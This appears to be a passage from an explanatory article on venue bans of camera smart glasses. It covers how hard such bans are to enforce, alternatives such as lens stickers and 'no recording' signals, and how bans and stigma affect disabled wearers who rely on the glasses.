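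Payne objected to location limits at Google because a wearer might get around them by putting the phone in airplane mode, and because using location data creates its own privacy risk. A venue could instead broadcast a "no recording" signal that the glasses receive directly, so Google would not need to know where the wearer was. But every maker's glasses would have to obey the signal, and someone could misuse a transmitter to switch off cameras elsewhere, as a police officer could at a protest.

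### Bans at the door

Venues can ban smart glasses without any agreement among manufacturers. Some in New York and London have done so, according to KSL. Aestumanda's *Calling smart glasses ‘predator technology’ ignores disabled people who rely on them*, an opinion article by Colin Hughes, mentions bans in some courts and on cruise ships. DEF CON, a hacker conference, banned glasses that can record from its 2026 event, including those with prescription lenses.

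Courts restrict wearable devices to protect witnesses and jurors, exam rooms to prevent cheating, and cinemas to prevent piracy. The privacy reason is clearest at pools and gyms, where people undress.

Bans are easiest to enforce where staff already check or watch people, as in a court or an exam room. They are harder to enforce in changing rooms, where recording would do the most harm, because staff should not be watching people there. Elsewhere, staff have to recognise smart glasses that look like ordinary ones, and most people in HateAid's survey were not confident that they could recognise them. A ban still helps when staff miss a pair, because it gives bystanders a rule to cite and someone to complain to.

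A ban on camera glasses is harder to apply when they have prescription lenses, because someone with no other glasses can't simply leave them at the door. In January 2014, US federal agents questioned a man in an Ohio cinema because he had worn Google Glass with prescription lenses during the film. They found no recording of the film and let him go.

An opaque sticker over the lens would often be enough to protect bystanders. The wearer could still see, hear messages and take calls, and staff could check the sticker at a glance. It would not stop sound recording, so it suits a pool better than a confidential meeting. It also would not help a wearer who needs the camera.

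### What bans cost disabled wearers

Hughes, a former BBC producer who campaigns for accessible technology, cannot hold a phone or use its screen in the usual way. With Ray-Ban Meta glasses, he can start a video call by voice and show a friend what he sees as he moves around London. He says he had never been the family photographer before, but he used the glasses to film his elderly parents arriving at his home after more than three years apart during the pandemic.

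Someone who can't operate a phone could ask another person to do it, but would then need help with every picture. Blind and partially sighted people use camera glasses to read bills, identify buses and connect with sighted volunteers who describe what the camera shows. Some deaf people use glasses with live captions to follow conversations.

Stigma can have much the same effect as a ban. Hughes objects to the label "pervert glasses" because it treats every wearer as an abuser. A blind person in a supermarket may be using the glasses to identify a product, but a shopper who has read about covert filming can't tell. Hughes also accepts that the harassment is real, says he does not trust Meta uncritically and supports clear restrictions in changing rooms, medical settings and courtrooms.

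In Aestumanda, Hughes proposes that venues should distinguish recording from other functions, and that organisations should assess how a restriction would affect disabled people before imposing it. He also proposes that safeguards should work with every method of controlling the glasses. He rejects the idea that glasses should record only after a spoken command, because some disabled people cannot speak and voice assistants do not reliably understand some who can.

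The distinction between recording and other functions works well for calls, music and messages, which don't need the camera. It works less well when a blind person asks the glasses where the lockers are, because the camera takes a picture to answer and bystanders can't tell whether the glasses will keep it. Makers could offer an assistive mode that answers questions but can't save anything, and give it its own light pattern. People nearby would have to trust that mode, which will be hard in a changing room, so a pool might do better to offer a staff member as a guide.

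Elsewhere, an exemption for assistive use is easier to justify. The Dutch regulator's advice against buying the glasses covered only general use, and California's vetoed bill would have exempted some assistive uses. British and American disability laws require many venues to make reasonable adjustments, so a blanket ban may be open to legal challenge.

Staff also have to decide what proof to accept for an exemption. If they accept anyone's word, a man who wants to film women can falsely claim a disability. If they demand a medical letter, disabled visitors have to disclose private health information to get in. A white cane or guide dog is often enough proof for a blind visitor, but a deaf person with caption glasses may have nothing to show and would have to explain their hearing loss at each venue.
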